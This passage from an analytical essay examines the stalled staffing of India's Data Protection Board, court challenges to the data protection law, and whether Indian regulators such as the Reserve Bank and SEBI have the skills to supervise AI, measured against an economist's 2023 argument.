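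But on 14 November the Board still had no chairperson or members. Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026) reports that the ministry had invited applications on 6 May for the five posts. Meanwhile, courts had been referring litigants to the Board, as *India's Data Protection Board* (Chaudhary, 2026) noted in August.

The vacancies support Burman's warning that the law would depend on how the government made appointments. They also undermine his hope that standards would emerge from the Board's decisions, because a Board without members cannot decide anything. Companies preparing for May 2027 have to interpret the Act themselves. The delay is weaker evidence for his argument about capacity, because a ministry that failed to fill five posts in six months might have left a larger authority empty too. It is still unknown whether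 a fully staffed regulator could have coped.

The Act also faces challenges in the Supreme Court. On 27 October the court asked the government to respond to a petition from an association of 21 digital news publishers, but refused to suspend the law before hearing the government's side, according to Roy and Chatterjee in *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law*. The court listed the case for 17 November with other pending petitions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026). It is unclear what happened at that hearing.

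The publishers object to section 36, which they say lets the government demand any information from a data fiduciary without court approval or proof that it is necessary. In 2020 Burman made a similar complaint about a clause in the 2019 bill that let the government demand non-personal data. In 2023 he welcomed the removal of that clause but did not discuss section 36.

The publishers also want an exemption for journalism. The 2019 bill had a partial one, but the Act has none, and Burman's 2023 paper does not mention the omission. Other petitioners are challenging an amendment that the Act made to the Right to Information Act. Debayan Roy reports in *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information?* that the amendment removed the clause allowing officials to disclose personal information in the public interest. The judges have said they will have to balance access to information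 against privacy. Burman's paper does not discuss that amendment either, so his warnings about state power cover only part of what is now before the court.

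## Whether regulators can supervise AI

Burman appears to have published only one article on artificial intelligence (AI), *The regulator's challenge in the age of AI*, a column in The Indian Express on 19 December 2023. (Anirudh Suri, who has written AI papers for Carnegie India, is a different person.) Burman argued that regulators must build skills about as fast as AI creates new risks. The White House had recently issued an executive order on AI, the European Union had agreed on a law, and Britain had hosted a safety summit. Burman expected these efforts to run into a practical problem, because the agencies enforcing the new rules would first have to learn how to do so.

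### The argument for building skills

Burman thought AI would spread widely because it could do many kinds of work and was improving quickly. Banks were already using it to detect fraud, and Indian insurers were using it to manage risk. He also expected it to change how accountants, auditors and corporate lawyers work, and therefore what their professional bodies have to check.

Existing regulators would have to enforce any AI rules in these fields, and Burman thought two common tools would be useless to them without new skills. One is disclosure, in which a firm reports where it uses AI, as the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) had required of mutual funds since 2019. The other is the algorithmic audit, which examines each stage of a model's life cycle to learn how the model works and whether its use causes harm.

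Suppose an auditor finds that a bank's loan approval model is equally accurate for men and women but rejects more women. The bank's supervisor has to know whether accuracy was the right thing to compare, and whether the test data resembled the bank's real applicants. A supervisor who can't judge these questions can only confirm that the bank filed a report.

Burman is probably right about audits and disclosures that only a regulator sees. Public disclosures are different because an investor or journalist may spot a problem the regulator has missed.

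The Reserve Bank of India had reportedly hired the consulting firms McKinsey and Accenture to provide advanced analytics for its supervision. Burman said that a regulator must still be able to judge its consultants' work, and that relying on outsiders for a core duty could become "problematic" over time. He did not explain why, but one possibility is a conflict of interest, since large consulting firms also advise banks.

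Burman also considered whether markets could make regulation unnecessary. Consumer preferences might slow the adoption of AI, but he thought this strengthened the case for regulation, which could make people more willing to accept AI products. He considered private incentives inadequate in critical sectors such as banking and insurance.

He concluded that the central government should work out how to build these skills across the state. The main challenge, he wrote, was "to develop the capability to develop capabilities". He expected that without coordination, progress would be uneven and enterprising regulators would borrow expertise from private firms. India had moved much of its government from paper to digital systems over two decades, but nobody had properly explained how, so there was no method to copy.

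This last step is the least developed. If nobody knows how the Indian state acquired its digital skills, neither does the central government, and Burman gave no reason to expect it to learn faster than the Reserve Bank would. He did not name a body to coordinate the work or estimate its cost. He also did not say which AI rules India should adopt or discuss the dangers of the most capable models, such as their use in cyberattacks. Some of these omissions are to be expected in a newspaper column, but the proposal depends on the coordinating body he did not name.

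### Existing laws or a new one

Much of the Indian debate has been about whether to pass an AI law. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, had long held that the government would consider one when the time was right. In July 2026 he still thought new rules under existing laws had dealt adequately with early problems such as deepfakes, but he added that "we may need to make a new law" (Kumar 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*).

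Sujeet Kumar (2025), in *Put capacity ahead of regulation for global competitiveness in AI*, argued that India could build an enviable AI industry if it put capability before "premature regulation". He used "capability" to mean the industry's ability to compete, whereas Burman meant the state's ability to supervise.

Sanjeev Sanyal, a member of the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council, called instead for a new regulatory system modelled on the one for financial markets. According to Business Today's *‘SEBI for AI’* (2025), he feared that a "black-box" system that no human fully understood could fail. He wanted all companies operating in India, including foreign ones, to be required to explain how their AI works.

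Burman's argument is compatible with both positions but raises a problem for each. If India relies on existing laws, its regulators are already applying them to AI, so the lack of a new law is no reason to put off training. The problem is greater for Sanyal, because a duty to explain an AI system achieves little unless someone at the regulator can understand the explanation and tell when it is wrong.

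Burman did not discuss creating a single AI regulator, which could gather scarce experts in one place. But such a regulator would have to understand banks, hospitals and telecom companies, and he had opposed the proposed Data Protection Authority partly because its remit was so broad.

### The government's plans

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) held seventeen interviews with officials, executives and other specialists, and reported that the Indian government had wavered on AI regulation since 2022. The government later chose flexible guidelines over rigid rules. In *Is India's Light Touch the Smartest Way to Govern AI?* (2026), Indra Chourasia, an industry adviser at the IT company TCS, defended that choice as good for innovation.

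Flexible guidelines make the problem Burman raises harder in one respect. A supervisor can use a checklist to see whether a lending model complies with a detailed rule, but has to use judgement to decide whether it meets a broad standard such as fairness.

By April 2026 the government had created a central body, the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group. Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that unnamed officials expected the group to push for a single legal framework covering every company that offers AI in India. A separate committee with members from industry and the Indian Institutes of Technology would advise it.

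This group is the nearest thing yet to the coordinator that Burman wanted, but its main tasks are different. Besides the legal framework, officials spoke of funding a few uses of AI in health, farming and education, and of retraining workers who might lose their jobs. They did not list training for regulators among the priorities. Policy Circle's *AI regulation* is also cautious about the group, noting that India has not decided between a central AI regulator, a network of existing regulators and a mixture of the two.

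Under the central government's IndiaAI Mission, the IT ministry produced an AI competency framework for public officials. This is a step towards what Burman proposed, but a framework only sets out what officials should know, and it is unclear how many have been trained under it.

The plan for a law moved forward in the autumn and then stalled. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. The paper would be the basis for what Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) calls a "techno-legal" framework. On 23 October he said that the risks of AI now justified a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Only months earlier, the government had thought a law covering all sectors was not yet needed.

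By 6 December the consultation paper was late, and the ministry blamed developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026)). If that is the real reason, the delay supports Burman's warning that regulators would struggle to keep pace, but it also shows a gap in his article, which left out those models.

### Skills at the Reserve Bank and SEBI

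Financial regulators have moved faster than the ministry. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Governance* (Malik, 2026) and *Governing the AI elephant* (Tandon, 2026) describe most of the steps below.

| Date | Regulator | Step | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | SEBI | Brokers, mutual funds and others must report their AI systems every quarter | Binding |
| February 2025 | SEBI | Regulated firms are responsible for the AI tools they use | Binding |
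| June 2025 | SEBI | Draft guidelines on testing, bias and disclosure | Not final |
| August 2025 | Reserve Bank | Committee report with 26 recommendations | Not binding |
| May 2026 | SEBI | Instructions on AI and cybersecurity, and a task force | In effect |
| June 2026 | Insurance regulator | Seven-member group on AI | Under study |

The Reserve Bank's committee made an argument close to Burman's in its report, RBI (2025), warning that regulators who do not understand AI could accidentally hold back innovation or overlook serious problems. It recommended continuous training for supervisors and suggested that the Reserve Bank consider an AI institute to provide it. It also recommended a standing committee, with outside experts, to advise the Reserve Bank for an initial five years.

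Only one of the committee's eight members worked at the Reserve Bank. The others included one person each from HDFC Bank, Microsoft India and the law firm Trilegal. Outside members are normal on such committees, and Reserve Bank staff helped to draft the report, so the membership is weak evidence that the Reserve Bank lacked its own experts. But it fits Burman's forecast that active regulators would turn to the private sector.

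The committee's other proposals would give supervisors much more material to review. Banks would keep an inventory of their models, report AI failures and commission audits. For medium- and high-risk uses, they would also carry out "red teaming" at least twice a year, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Supervisors would have access to the results.

Supervisors would then have to judge how effective these safeguards were. The committee proposed leniency for a bank the first time its AI fails, if the bank had taken measures such as red teaming and independent audits. The bank would still have to compensate its customers. A supervisor who cannot tell a thorough test from a superficial one would end up excusing banks because their paperwork was in order, which is the situation Burman warned about.

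The timetable adds to this worry, because the committee scheduled the standing committee for the short term but the training and the institute for the medium term. It suggested an initial fund of 50 billion rupees for shared data, computing and innovation, and gave no figure for the institute. It is unclear whether the Reserve Bank has started on either the institute or the standing committee.

SEBI has the longest record. Its 2019 reporting duty covers other firms besides the mutual funds Burman mentioned, and even firms that don't use AI have to file a return. In April 2026 the National Stock Exchange was still enforcing the duty, with a deadline and penalties for late filing. Malik calls these reports the backbone of SEBI's view of AI in the markets. The penalties show that SEBI wants the reports, but no public evidence settles Burman's question of whether its staff can evaluate them.

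SEBI has also reduced its need for technical knowledge by making regulated firms responsible for the AI tools they use. It proposed this in a paper for its board, and the rule followed in February 2025. If a broker's software gives bad advice, the broker cannot blame the company that sold it. Tandon points out that both SEBI and the Reserve Bank are concentrating on who is responsible for the technology and avoiding rules about the technology itself.

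This is the best reply to Burman, who did not consider it in 2023. A regulator can punish a firm for causing harm without understanding its model, but it must first discover the harm, which is difficult when the victims cannot see it. Someone whose loan application fails seldom learns whether a model treated other applicants better. Holding firms responsible may be enough for losses that customers notice, such as an unauthorised payment, but regulators will probably still need the audits, and people who can read them, to find hidden discrimination.

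SEBI consulted on such checks in June 2025 in its *Guidelines for Responsible Usage of AI/ML in Indian Securities Markets*. The draft proposed that firms test a model alongside live market traffic before releasing it, and audit it regularly for bias. According to Malik, it also called for training, but for the data scientists who build the models. On 19 August 2026, SEBI's chair was still promising to issue guidelines shortly (Bulusu, *SEBI plans guidelines for responsible AI use in trading*, 2026).

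SEBI's May 2026 circular, which went to more than ten thousand firms, concerns cybersecurity, including AI tools that find weaknesses in software. It does not make the draft rules on bias or disclosure binding, so Malik goes too far in reading it as a sign that the 2025 principles are moving towards enforcement. The circular does show SEBI building some expertise on powerful models, through a task force on AI-driven cyber threats. A supervisor trained to audit lending models, the kind of skill Burman had in mind, would not necessarily be able to work on those threats.

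His forecast of uneven progress has held up well so far. The insurance regulator set up its group ten months after the Reserve Bank's committee reported. Law.asia's *Call for focused approach to AI regulation in India* reports that businesses are uncertain because AI requirements are scattered across the financial, telecom and competition regulators, each with its own interpretation.

Regulators have also been slow to use sandboxes for AI, though these are one of the more direct ways to learn about it. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tries out a product with real users while the regulator supervises and sees how the product behaves. India's financial regulators already run sandboxes, but BasisPoint Insight's *Can India's Light-Touch AI Regulation Deliver Brilliance Without the Roulette Risk* notes that they have not yet opened one devoted to AI. The Reserve Bank's committee recommended one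 in 2025. It would give supervisors practice with real AI systems before they had to judge a bank's audit of its own systems.
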